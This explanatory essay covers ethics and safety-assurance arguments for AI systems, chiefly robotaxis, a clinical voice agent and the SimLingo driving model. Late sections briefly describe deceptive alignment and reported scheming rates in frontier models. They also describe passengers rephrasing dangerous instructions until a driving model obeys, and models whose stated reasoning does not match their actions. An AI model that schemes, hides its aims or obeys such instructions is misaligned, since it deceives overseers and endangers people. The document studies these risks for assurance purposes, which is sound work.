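The *beneficence* argument is that the service benefits identified groups, such as passengers, pedestrians, workers, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council. For each benefit, the team records its type, its likelihood, its importance to that group and how the team will monitor it. The team needs empirical evidence for the likelihood. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".

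The *non-maleficence* argument is that the service causes no unjustified harm. It treats each hazard in the same way, but uses severity instead of importance. The hazards include collisions, anxiety, cameras that record passers-by, models that detect some pedestrians less reliably than others, and environmental damage from making the cars.

The *autonomy* argument covers only people in direct contact with the service. The cars must not pressure or deceive them, and must take into account the facts they would consider relevant. For example, a lone passenger at night might not want the car to pick up a drunken stag party. People should also be able to give informed consent, and to stop or avoid a car that malfunctions. Pedestrians can't individually consent to every passing robotaxi, so Porter and colleagues accept consent from a trustworthy regulator on their behalf.

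Each of these three arguments produces a matrix that lists the benefits, the remaining risks or the constraints on autonomy for every group. The *justice* argument addresses whether the distribution is equitable, based on all three matrices, and is the only argument that directly supports the top claim.

The *transparency* argument requires enough true, relevant and clear information for outsiders to check the rest of the ethics argument. That information includes the team's decisions as well as how the machine works. If robotaxis repeatedly failed to hand control to a human operator in certain places, investigators might need to know who had changed the training data and why.

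### A group that bears the risk and gets no benefit

Suppose that robotaxis replace every human-driven taxi at the station. The table combines the three matrices for four groups, with invented figures.

| Group | Benefit | Injuries a year, before and after | Other remaining risks | Constraint on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Cheaper and more frequent trips | 20 → 5 | Cameras in the car | May have to share with strangers |
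| Pedestrians | Safer streets | 12 → 4 | Cameras on the street | Cannot opt out |
| Residents beside the waiting area | None | 3 → 5 | Noise at night | Cannot opt out |
| Displaced taxi drivers | None | 5 → 0 | Lost income | No say in the decision |

Total injuries fall by 65%, from 40 to 14. But residents beside the waiting area suffer more injuries than before, because empty cars circle their streets between trips.

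The justice argument first rules out certain combinations of roles. No group may bear only risk, no group that bears risk for a minimal benefit may go uncompensated, and nobody who bears risk may have their autonomy unduly constrained. The residents bear only risk, so the top claim fails even though the average risk has fallen. Porter and colleagues take as a working assumption that deploying the service would be unacceptable if the team cannot change this.

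The displaced drivers have a similar objection. Their work injuries fall to zero only because they have lost their jobs. A developer could count this as a safety benefit and make the drivers' row appear to pass, so someone other than the developer should check what counts as a benefit.

The team could move the waiting area, limit the number of empty cars, and pay to retrain the drivers. It would then consider whether the service entrenches existing inequalities. For example, wheelchair users might be unable to board the cars, or poorer residents might have to travel further to find affordable transport.

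The last step is *reflective equilibrium*, a procedure associated with Rawls. The team and representatives of the affected groups compare their judgements about the case with ethical principles and with technical, legal and financial facts. They adjust the plan until everyone can endorse it without an unpalatable compromise. In Porter and colleagues' example, agreement might depend on the council publishing air-quality data and reconsidering the service if air quality falls below an agreed standard.

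Giving a small group this much power is controversial. Suppose that 1,000 people live beside the waiting area and 40,000 pedestrians use the rest of the district. Each resident's yearly risk of injury rises by 2 in 1,000, while each pedestrian's falls by 0.2 in 1,000. Scanlon compares objections one person at a time, so each resident has a stronger complaint than any pedestrian. Someone who adds up injuries would reply that, on average, the service prevents eight injuries to pedestrians each year and causes two to residents.

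The residents should get a safer waiting area if one is possible. If not, the definition of acceptability looks one-sided, because it covers only objections to deploying the service. A pedestrian whom a human taxi driver will injure next year could reasonably object to a decision *not* to deploy it. A fair argument would compare the strongest objections to both decisions.

### What Waymo's crash record supports

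Real robotaxis already provide evidence for some of these claims. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Compared with human drivers in similar conditions, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries, 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

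These figures belong under the likelihood claims in the beneficence and non-maleficence arguments. They are strong evidence that the cars reduce injuries on average, for pedestrians as well as passengers, but they do not show how the reduction is distributed. Suppose human drivers would have injured 100 pedestrians over some distance, five of them children. A fleet that injured 93% fewer would injure seven. If five of those seven were children, children would be no safer than with human drivers, but the overall reduction would still be 93%.

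Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, pointed out to Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so data from earlier miles may not apply to the current cars. An operator could report results separately for each major software version, though a new version would start with few miles and wide margins of error.

Reimer also stressed that remote staff help the cars when they run into problems, and argued that companies should be open about this. This openness matters for the autonomy argument because passengers who believe no human is involved are consenting to a different service from the one they receive.

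On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after finding that they were an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). According to Sataua, three cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame six days earlier. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a car had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but kept operating on city streets.

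Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in a count of injury crashes. In PRAISE, they are evidence against the claim that the operator will keep hazards under control for as long as the service runs. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction and corrective measures, but the regulator said that cars had continued to enter construction zones. The San Francisco incident is also evidence against the autonomy argument, which requires that people can physically stop a car when necessary.

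The ban does not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous on freeways than human drivers, who also drive into closed lanes. It also does not directly refute the claim about the hypothetical service, which stays within a small part of a city. But cities have roadworks and police officers too, so the team would need to test how its cars respond to both.

### Which pedestrians the cars notice and stop for

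The newest evidence on unequal treatment of pedestrians is about the decision to stop for them. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose language models, which some researchers want to use for driving decisions. They took 3,157 descriptions of real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, added personal details such as "blind" or "female", and asked each model whether the car should stop.

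Qwen-3, a small model, stopped for 92% of pedestrians whose description did not mention gender, but for only 61% of those described as female and 10% of those described as paralysed. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of paralysed pedestrians and at least 99.6% of those in the other disability categories. With GPT-4o, a much larger model, most differences were not statistically significant.

This is good evidence about the text models, because only the personal details changed between versions of a scene. The researchers could not do the same with photographs, so they selected images in which a model had classified the pedestrian as wanting to cross and the car as needing to stop. They then compared the model's stopping decisions with its predictions about the pedestrian's personal details. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of people it classed as fair-skinned and 0% of those it classed as dark-skinned.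 SPHINX stopped for 20% of people it classed as Black and 10% of those it classed as White. Both models stopped so rarely that they would fail a basic safety requirement for every group.

None of these tests involved a deployed car. In PRAISE, they would identify a hazard for any robotaxi that used such a model, and the team would have to repeat the tests on its own system.

Other studies test whether a detector finds the pedestrian at all. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors were biased against people seen from the side and people standing with their legs parallel. People seen from the side are usually crossing the car's path, so this bias affects them when a miss is most dangerous. A team that compared only ages, sexes and skin tones would overlook it.

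The evidence on age is the most consistent. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight research detectors, and all eight missed a significantly larger share of children than of adults. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. An earlier audit, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), also found that the leading detectors performed worse on children. Li and colleagues suggest that this is partly because children are smaller and so occupy fewer pixels.

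The results for skin tone are mixed. Li and colleagues found that detectors missed an average of 30.2% of light-skinned and 29.7% of dark-skinned pedestrians, which is not a significant difference. Three detectors showed significant gaps, and all three missed light-skinned people more often. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite other research that found lower precision for darker-skinned people in poor light. A robotaxi team would need to test its own detector at night before relying on either result.

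These miss rates are much higher than those of a working robotaxi, which usually combines cameras with other sensors and sees the same person in many successive images. The extra images help less than they would if the detector's errors were independent, because a child behind a parked car may be hard to see in all of them. With independent errors, a detector that missed a child in 26% of images would miss the child in ten successive images about one time in 700,000. The studies justify a separate claim about children in the non-maleficence argument, but they do not measure how often a robotaxi would hit a child.

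### When the principles conflict

Li and colleagues' figures also show how equality can conflict with safety.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster RCNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 points |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 points |

CSP has the smallest gap of the eight detectors, but it misses almost twice as many children as Faster RCNN. Choosing CSP for the sake of equality would make children less safe and benefit nobody.

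*Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) discusses two ideas that help here. *Maximin* means choosing the option that is best for the worst-off group. Children are the worst-off group with either detector, and Faster RCNN misses fewer of them, so maximin favours Faster RCNN. *Proportionality* means that a method must suit the problem and interfere as little as possible with other ethical aims. A team could not, for example, justify recording every child's face indefinitely if temporary recordings would improve the detector just as much.

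Maximin is less convincing when a tiny gain for one group would place a large burden on everyone else. Suppose a lower speed limit would prevent one minor injury a year among residents but double every journey time in the city. Maximin would favour the lower limit if the residents were the worst-off group, but many people would think the benefit too small to justify the longer journeys. In the justice argument, such cases are left to negotiation, which is sensible as long as the team records why it accepted or rejected the trade-off.

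Protecting people's privacy can also make bias harder to find. GPT-4o refused to guess the ethnicity, gender and other characteristics of pedestrians in photographs, so Yoldas and colleagues could not include the model in their image tests. They suggest removing personal details from scene descriptions before a model decides whether to stop. That could prevent prejudice against women or religious minorities, but it could endanger a blind pedestrian, who may need the car to stop sooner.

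### Turning principles into rules that a team can test

The principle "respect autonomy" is too general for an engineer to test. The SLEEC method, named after social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, turns such principles into rules about what a machine should do in particular circumstances. A well-known example is a robot that helps a person with limited mobility get dressed.

The team first links a principle to things the robot can detect and do. It then writes a default rule and looks for exceptions with the help of users, carers, lawyers and ethicists. For example, respect for autonomy suggests that the robot should open the curtains when the user asks. Privacy suggests an exception if the user is undressed. But a refusal could upset someone who badly wants the curtains open, so the rule needs an exception to the exception:

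*When the user asks for open curtains, open them, unless the user is undressed, in which case explain the problem and leave them closed, unless the user is very distressed, in which case open them.*

Engineers can add time limits to the rules and use software to look for conflicts between them. Suppose one rule requires the robot to call for help within a minute of a fall, and another forbids calls without the user's consent. If a user has refused consent and then falls, the robot can't obey both rules. The team has to decide in advance which rule takes priority, and should involve the user in that decision.

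A similar rule might require the robotaxi to stop within 30 seconds when a passenger asks to get out. If stopping there is dangerous, the car would have to tell the passenger and stop at the next safe place. A team could test this with hundreds of simulated requests and include the results as evidence in the autonomy argument. A second rule might require the car to stay behind police vehicles that are holding back traffic.

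Passing such tests would show that the car follows the rule when it correctly recognises the situation. A car that does not recognise the police vehicles could break the second rule on the road even if its decision software is perfect, so the claim that the car follows this rule also needs evidence from the detection tests. Passing the decision tests would also not show that 30 seconds is the right limit, since a frightened passenger might want a shorter one.

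Rules for the car, such as when to brake, also cover only part of the ethics argument, because they cannot compensate displaced taxi drivers. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* (2026), which concerns drones for medical triage, similarly argues that trustworthiness comes from governance, documentation and oversight as well as code. In the robotaxi case, the council might need a binding agreement with the operator on retraining drivers, which the team would cite as evidence in the justice argument.

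### PRAISE applied to a clinical voice agent

The robotaxi service is imaginary, but researchers have tried PRAISE on a real system. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) applies it to Dora, a voice agent made by Ufonia that telephones patients for routine conversations, such as a check-up after cataract surgery. Twelve NHS trusts had commissioned Dora. The University of York describes the study as its evaluation of PRAISE with Ufonia.

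The team already had useful evidence of performance. In one study, Dora's recommendations had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 86% compared with an ophthalmologist's. In another, of the 742 patients who completed a call, 445 (60%) no longer needed an appointment with a clinician.

Kaas and colleagues then worked through the pattern in four workshops and found good support for the benefits to patients and hospitals, but much less for the benefits to clinicians. Dora might free clinicians from repetitive calls, or it might leave them with only the difficult cases and wear them out faster. Trainees might lose the chance to practise on simple cases. Frontline clinicians also had little say in whether their hospital adopted Dora, yet they might be blamed if it made a mistake. Kaas and colleagues call this position a "moral crumple zone" because the person nearest the system is held responsible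 for something they barely control.

Patients who did not speak English or had a cognitive impairment were also at a disadvantage, because they could not use the calls. They might still benefit indirectly from shorter waits for follow-up, which had averaged six weeks on one cataract pathway and now had a target of three to four.

The team found no clearly unacceptable combination of roles, provided that the limits on patients' and clinicians' autonomy were not "undue", a question it left open. The proposed changes included offering patients a call from a person, giving them a number to ring with concerns, and clarifying who is responsible when Dora makes a mistake.

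This is modest evidence that PRAISE is useful, because the accuracy studies compared Dora with an ophthalmologist and could not have revealed the risk to clinicians. However, Dora was already in routine use, so the exercise did not inform the decision to deploy it. Kaas and colleagues also do not report that anyone made the proposed changes. They describe their results as interim and planned further workshops with patients' representatives, frontline clinicians and regulators. Until those groups have taken part, the argument can't establish that they have no reasonable objection.

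### Vagueness, hard cases and who decides

Porter and colleagues discuss Munn's criticism of ethical principles for AI. Munn calls them meaningless because nobody defines the contested terms or explains how to settle conflicts between principles, isolated because engineers ignore them, and toothless because nobody enforces them.

PRAISE answers the charge of isolation fairly well, since it requires hazards, evidence and monitoring, which engineers already know from safety cases. It only partly answers the charge of vagueness. A rule that no group may bear only risk is specific enough for the robotaxi service to fail it, but "undue" constraints and "unjustified" harm still lack definitions, and the Dora team could not reach a firm conclusion without them.

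Porter and colleagues answer the objection about enforcement by predicting that companies will find ethics harder to ignore as regulators build it into their approval of new systems. That is no defence of the pattern where approval doesn't depend on ethics. California could take Waymo's cars off the freeways because it controls the permits. A city that wanted to enforce the justice argument would need a similar power, such as a licence that lapses if the operator breaks its promises to residents.

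Some medical ethicists object to principles for a different reason. They hold that hard cases are unique, and that we should judge them by comparing them with clear cases instead of working through a list. A template could lead a team to fill in every box and miss what is most troubling about a situation. Porter and colleagues reply that a template can be a starting point for deliberation, and that a team can use both principles and comparisons. For example, the team could compare displaced taxi drivers with dockers who lost their jobs to container ships, and ask what compensation the dockers were owed.

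A template also can't supply a common scale for different kinds of harm. Kaas and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to compare a patient's health with a clinician's professional skills, or either with a loss of autonomy. Any method that considers all three has this difficulty. The matrices at least show each kind of harm separately, which a single score would not.

The most serious concern is that the developer may end up judging whether objections to its own product are reasonable. Porter and colleagues recognise that powerful parties may dominate the discussion. They recommend adequate representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep it focused on what everyone could accept. The Dora workshops did not yet meet this standard, because three of the six authors worked for Ufonia and the others were at York, where researchers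 had developed PRAISE.

An independent ethicist may not be enough if the developer chooses and pays them. Under a participatory approach to setting the claims, affected groups could choose their own representatives instead. They could also publish any objection they still hold at the end. In an assurance case, each objection would be a challenge to the top claim, and the developer would have to answer it in public.

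The developer also influences who counts as affected. Porter and colleagues leave open whether the argument should include the people who mine the minerals for the cars, the workers who label the training images, or future generations. Including everyone could make the argument unmanageable, but leaving a group out removes its row from all three matrices, so its objection can no longer defeat the claim.

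## Arguing the safety of a driving system built on a general-purpose model

If a robotaxi company let passengers give instructions in ordinary language, a passenger might tell the car to do something dangerous. Porter and colleagues' example does not cover this hazard. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) outlines a safety case for SimLingo, a research system that accepts such instructions.

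### What SimLingo takes in and produces

SimLingo is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a model that takes in images and text and produces text and movements. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) built it from InternVL2-1B, a small general-purpose model that answers questions about pictures. They trained that model further on 3.1 million samples of driving by a rule-based program in CARLA, a driving simulator.

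The model receives a picture from a forward-facing camera, the car's speed, and directions, given as map coordinates or a command such as "turn left". It first produces a short comment on what the car should do and why. It then predicts two sets of points. One set gives the car's position every quarter of a second, which determines its speed, and the other gives its position every metre along the path, which determines the steering.

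Recordings of good driving are a poor way to teach a model to respond to instructions, because the model can usually predict what the car will do next from the picture alone. The team therefore calculated other possible movements for the same scene, including driving onto the pavement or into an object, and paired each with an instruction. The model should reject unsafe instructions unless a setting called the Dreamer flag is on, in which case it should produce the movement for any instruction, however dangerous, but the movement is not carried out.

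### The hazards and the two argument patterns

Yu and colleagues used *hazard analysis and risk assessment*, a standard method in the car industry. Engineers list a vehicle's functions, consider how each could fail in each driving situation, and rate how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. SimLingo's five functions are processing camera images, reaching the destination, commenting on the driving, matching actions to language, and rejecting dangerous instructions. The nine situations are intersections, lane changes, U-turns, overtaking, speeding up, holding a constant speed, slowing down, stopping and reversing.

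The researchers also added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows an acceptable instruction. They then wrote two argument patterns. The Reject Instruction pattern is used to argue that the system rejects dangerous instructions, with the claim divided by situation. The Accept Adequate Instructions pattern is used to argue that the system accepts safe instructions, with the claim divided in the same way. Both patterns support the top claim that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. The context for that claim is the CARLA simulator, with a camera as the sensor and vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly.

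The second pattern is a good addition because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. Yu and colleagues justify it partly by noting that SimLingo could get penalty points in the simulator if it refused safe instructions. A better reason is that a passenger who shouts "stop" may have seen a child the camera missed.

Dividing the claims by situation also makes some problems easy to spot. SimLingo's camera faces forward, so it can't detect anyone behind the car if a passenger tells it to reverse. Renz and colleagues found that it could not follow an instruction to make a U-turn, a manoeuvre absent from its training data. A developer would have to add a sensor and more training, or exclude both manoeuvres from the operating context.

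Yu and colleagues looked for evidence for each of the lowest-level claims in the system's existing documents and ran no new tests. They leave several matters for later work, including ambiguous or adversarial instructions, conflicts between inputs, explainability and ethical decisions. Leaving out adversarial instructions is a serious gap, because a passenger who wants the car to run a red light may keep rephrasing the request until it works.

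### What the existing documents can support

On a benchmark of 220 simulated routes, each about 150 metres long, SimLingo completed 67% without an infraction. It succeeded in 88% of the scenarios that required emergency braking and 53% of those that required giving way. Its overall and braking results were far better than those of earlier systems, but several of those systems had already reached 50% on giving way. The routes are deliberately difficult, but SimLingo still failed about 72 of them over a total distance of 33 kilometres.

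The benchmark's average score of 85 out of 100 is less reassuring than it looks. A completed route starts at 100, and the benchmark multiplies this by 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. The successful routes all scored 100, so the others must have averaged about 54. A completed route with one collision would score about the same, but unfinished routes or several smaller infractions could also explain the average. A safety case would need the number of each kind of failure.

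The evidence about instructions is even weaker. With the Dreamer flag on, SimLingo followed 73% of its test instructions, which included instructions to drive into objects. A version without the special training followed about a quarter. Renz and colleagues report no rate for rejecting unsafe instructions with the flag off, so the main claim in the Reject Instruction pattern has no quantitative support.

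The training labels for "safe" and "unsafe" also have limits. The team assigned them by checking for collisions over the next ten recorded steps, about 2.5 seconds, and assuming that other road users would keep to their recorded paths. An instruction that causes a crash after four seconds could therefore count as safe. A test that used the same labels would repeat the error, much as the wildfire team's internal test did with hot cities.

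A proper test would also have to be large. To show with 95% confidence that SimLingo obeys fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous instructions, a team would need to try about 3,000 of them without a failure. Doing this for each of the nine situations would take about 27,000 trials, and these would still cover only the kinds of wording the team had thought of.

### Why a general-purpose model is harder to assure

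Habli and colleagues define a general-purpose model as one that its developers created without explicitly considering the system it would end up in. AMLAS derives requirements for training data from the hazards of a particular system. This is impossible when developers collected the data before the system existed, as they did for InternVL2.

A safety argument for SimLingo has to cover this earlier training, because driving skill can depend heavily on it. In a simpler version of SimLingo with a different image encoder, replacing the pretrained encoder with an untrained one cut the driving score from 6.87 to 0.45 on CARLA's harder official test.

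Test results for a general-purpose model may no longer hold after a team adapts it for driving. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about what causes a car to behave as it does in real street scenes. It compared four driving models with general-purpose models that shared the same language component, and all four driving models did worse, by between 2 and 34 percentage points. The effect depends on the test. SimLingo, which was adapted from InternVL2, commented on simulated driving much more accurately than the unadapted model did. A team therefore can't cite a result for the original model without repeating the test on the adapted one.

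Results in one setting may also not hold in another. Chembu and colleagues tested SimLingo on scenes from Boston and Singapore. Over three seconds, its predicted positions were wrong by an average of 4.65 metres, compared with 0.68 metres for the best driving model. An error that large could put a car in the next lane or well past a stop line. SimLingo learned to drive only in the CARLA simulator, so this does not contradict its good results there. But it shows why evidence about a model must be connected to a particular use, since a claim that SimLingo is safe in CARLA does not cover real roads, where people can be hurt.

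### The BIG argument as a connection

Habli and colleagues propose the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument to make this connection. A *balanced* argument considers safety alongside other ethical aims, such as privacy and fairness. An *integrated* argument links ethical, social and technical claims, so that a change in one leads people to re-examine the others. A *grounded* argument ties technical results to established safety practice, which starts from hazards.

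Habli and colleagues put an ethics argument at the top, using PRAISE. It rests on one or more system safety arguments, which follow SACE. An aviation service might need one for its ground equipment and another for its airborne equipment. Each system safety argument rests on arguments about the models inside the system. If developers trained a model for one task, its argument follows AMLAS.

The safety argument for a general-purpose model is different, and its top claim is that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. For each capability, the developer argues either that it cannot cause such an outcome or that something reduces the risk, such as safeguards, trustworthy behaviour by the model or oversight by a credible AI adviser. The developer must also define "unacceptable outcomes" and "credible".

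An optional link lets the argument for a purpose-specific model draw on one for a general-purpose model. SimLingo would need this link because it is a driving model built on InternVL2. Developers can also attach *confidence arguments* to individual steps. For example, they might use one to explain why Yu and colleagues' nine situations are enough, although the list does not mention parking or roadworks.

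Habli and colleagues illustrate the layers with different systems, including an aircraft, a sepsis model and a chatbot. They do not apply the whole structure to any single system, and they end by calling for case studies.

### One instruction traced through the layers

Suppose a passenger who is running late tells the car to "speed up" as it approaches a red light, with a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. The hazard is that the car obeys. The table shows what each layer of the BIG argument would have to establish.

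| Layer | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Pedestrians could not reasonably reject a car that takes instructions from its passengers | Who gains and who bears the risk, and the views of pedestrians |
| System | The car stops even if the model obeys the passenger | Tests of a separate braking system, and proof that passengers cannot turn on the Dreamer flag |
| Driving model | The model rejects the instruction | Rejection rates at red lights for different speeds, weather and wordings |
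| General-purpose model | The original model supplies a sound basis for recognising lights, people and instructions | Tests before and after the driving training |

The Dreamer flag belongs in the system layer because it reaches the model in the same prompt as the passenger's words. Yu and colleagues assume that SimLingo is in "action mode", which presumably means the flag is off. In a real car, someone would have to make sure it stayed off.

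Performance evidence would come mainly from the rejection rate and the braking tests. If the model obeyed 20 of every 1,000 dangerous instructions and a separate brake caught 95% of those, one would get through. But if the model obeyed because the camera missed the light, a brake that used the same camera might catch none of the 20.

Fairness evidence would show whether the protection works equally well for everyone. A team could compare rejection rates when the pedestrian is a child, an adult or a wheelchair user. Yoldas and colleagues found that some language models stopped less often for pedestrians described as paralysed, which is a good reason to check. The team should also compare passengers, because people with a strong accent would have less control over the car if it misunderstood them more often when they said "stop".

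When instructed to "speed up", SimLingo might comment that the car must stop for the red light. This explanation supports the rejection claim only if the predicted path also stops. Renz and colleagues warn that a model can report a red light while its actions accelerate the car. SimLingo completed 67% of routes without an infraction when it produced comments and 65% when it did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

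In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested the connection between stated reasoning and predicted path in four other driving models. They changed a model's stated reasoning, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", kept the images the same, and measured how far the predicted path moved. They then subtracted the effect of rewording the text without changing its meaning. The largest remaining effect was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

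They also checked whether unedited reasoning matched the path. A model called AutoVLA moved to the side given in its reasoning in 187 of 202 cases, whereas Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155. Bends in the road may explain part of Alpamayo-1.5's lower figure, since a car that moves slightly right on a road curving left still ends up further left. However, reversing AutoVLA's statements hardly changed its path. A safety case could use such statements to describe what the car is about to do, but could not assume that correcting a statement would correct the movement.

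Causal evidence would show whether the red light and the pedestrian affect what SimLingo does. In a simulator, a team could rerun the same scene with a green light, without the pedestrian or without the instruction. If the car stopped only when other cars had stopped, it would rely on a shortcut that fails on an empty road. Manalu and colleagues ran a similar test on three models by erasing objects from real images. The models stopped mentioning the erased objects, but their new paths did not always match their new reasoning.

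Asking the model about causes is a weaker test. SimLingo answered 34% of Chembu and colleagues' questions correctly, compared with 46% expected from guessing, though unreadable answers counted as wrong. Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with error in predicting the car's path (−0.1), but with so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Even so, good answers shouldn't replace a test of the car's movements.

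### Safety cases that argue from capabilities

Developers of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models, have mostly used a different kind of safety case, which concerns what a model could do wherever it is used, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In an *inability argument*, the developer defines the unacceptable outcome and works out what help a person would need to cause it. Testers then try hard to get that help from the model. If they fail, the developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause the outcome.

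It makes sense to argue this way because thousands of products may use one model, and its developer can't examine them all. Each company that builds a product also can't be expected to test the model for biological weapons risks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* adds that a structured argument helps outsiders find weaknesses in a developer's risk assessment, while leaving the developer free to choose suitable methods. Habli and colleagues also accept that some capabilities are worrying in any context, such as hiding behaviour during tests. They compare these to a *common cause failure*, a single fault that affects many parts of a system.

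However, an inability argument uses a model's weakness as evidence of safety, and a weak model can be dangerous in a car. A model as small as InternVL2-1B might easily pass a test for dangerous biological knowledge, but passing would not make the car safer for the pedestrian at the red light. The general-purpose part of the BIG argument has the same limitation, because its top claim is about capabilities that cause harm. For SimLingo, a developer would have to add a claim about the abilities the car needs.

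Habli and colleagues also argue that descriptions of dangerous capabilities already contain assumptions about use. Google DeepMind, for example, describes a model that significantly helps a non-expert develop known biological threats. Harm would also require a person who wants to cause it and can get the materials, so a full argument should also cover access to the model and to the materials.

### The criticism from safety engineers

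In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that frontier AI developers rely on the reputation of safety cases without following much of the method. They mainly object that developers wait until a model is finished and then argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in tests. They also criticise a published template that links evidence directly to the claim that a system "poses no risk" of a new kind of cyberattack, without an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

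SimLingo shows why the timing matters. A team that started after training would test the model with the Dreamer flag off, while one that started earlier would also consider whether to train a car to drive into objects on command. Renz and colleagues found that this training raised the share of successful routes from 65% to 67%, a gain about as large as the variation between training runs. That benefit is small given that the training teaches a dangerous ability, but a model that has never seen dangerous instructions may not learn to reject them. Either choice could be reasonable, but the team should make it before training and record why.

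Feakins and colleagues offer an alternative in Goal Structuring Notation. The top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact in a stated operating context. One branch covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the other covers *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. Each branch has controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. For weapons, these include removing dangerous material from the training data, checking users' identities and monitoring outputs.

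Much of the evidence in this alternative consists of placeholders, such as an "X% decrease" in harmful outputs after filtering the data, which would also be test results once filled in. The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because nobody can yet calculate what a large model will do from its training data the way engineers can calculate the load on a wing before building it. Testing therefore has to support more of the argument for a large model. The criticism is right about safety cases that contain only final tests, but it is not a reason to do less capability testing.

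### What developers and official bodies have published

Published work on safety cases for frontier models, up to early 2026, consists mainly of commitments, templates and partial examples. According to Feakins and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks. Habli and colleagues describe Anthropic's published examples as initial or preliminary. Neither paper identifies a complete safety case for a frontier model in use.

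The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have published templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. In 2025 AISI reported that writing a robust safety case for a frontier model remains difficult, and that such cases should cover more than the technical system. The second point brings AISI's position closer to the BIG argument. The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, both draw on the capability literature to define safety cases.

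Developers publish far more test results than safety arguments, often in *system cards*, which describe a model's risks and safeguards. Feakins and colleagues see an implicit safety argument in some of this material. For example, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method cut the rate of *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. To turn this into a safety case, a developer would have to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. An explanation that is adequate for a chatbot that drafts emails would not be adequate for a car.

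## When evidence from separate methods can be combined

The layered argument for SimLingo needed rejection rates, braking tests, comparisons between groups and simulator experiments to support one claim about one car. The three ways to combine such results are to calculate a single score from them, to place them in a shared causal model, and to connect them in a structured argument. With any of them, good results for the parts do not guarantee a good result for the whole.

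### Why good parts can make a bad whole

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of camera frames, and the car brakes too late only if the detector misses the same person three frames in a row. If errors in different frames are independent, this happens 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125% of the time, or once in 8,000 sequences. But errors may be correlated, because successive frames show the same person in the same light. If the detector never recognises one person in 20 and always finds everyone else, its miss rate per frame is still 5%, but it misses three frames in a row 5% of the time, which is 400 times as often. If a miss in one frame raises the chance of a miss in the next to 80%, three misses in a row happen 3.2% of the time.

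The miss rate per frame is the same in all three cases, so the team can't tell them apart by testing on unrelated images. It needs to count runs of consecutive misses in video.

A selection process can be unfair overall even if each step passes the same share of every group. Suppose an employer requires applicants to pass both a written test and an interview, and each step passes half of group A and half of group B. In group A, the same people pass both, so 50% get through. In group B, passing the test has no connection with passing the interview, so only 25% get through. An auditor who checked each step separately would find equal pass rates. If the employer required applicants to pass only one step, 50% of group A and 75% of group B would get through, so group A would be at a disadvantage instead.

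Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, studied such combinations mathematically. They mainly use *individual fairness*, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision have similar chances of a positive outcome. If p is a person's chance and D(u, v) is the difference between persons u and v that matters for the decision, on a scale from 0 to 1, the condition is

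|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v).

Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any non-trivial D, some individually fair classifiers are unfair in combination when a person needs only one success among several. For example, suppose two students differ in qualifications by 0.1, and each of two colleges admits the stronger student with probability 20% and the weaker with probability 10%. Each college is fair on its own, but the students' chances of getting at least one place are 36% and 19%, a gap of 17 points where the condition allows 10. They also find no general guarantee of fairness when a person needs two successes, such as a college place and enough financial aid to take it up.

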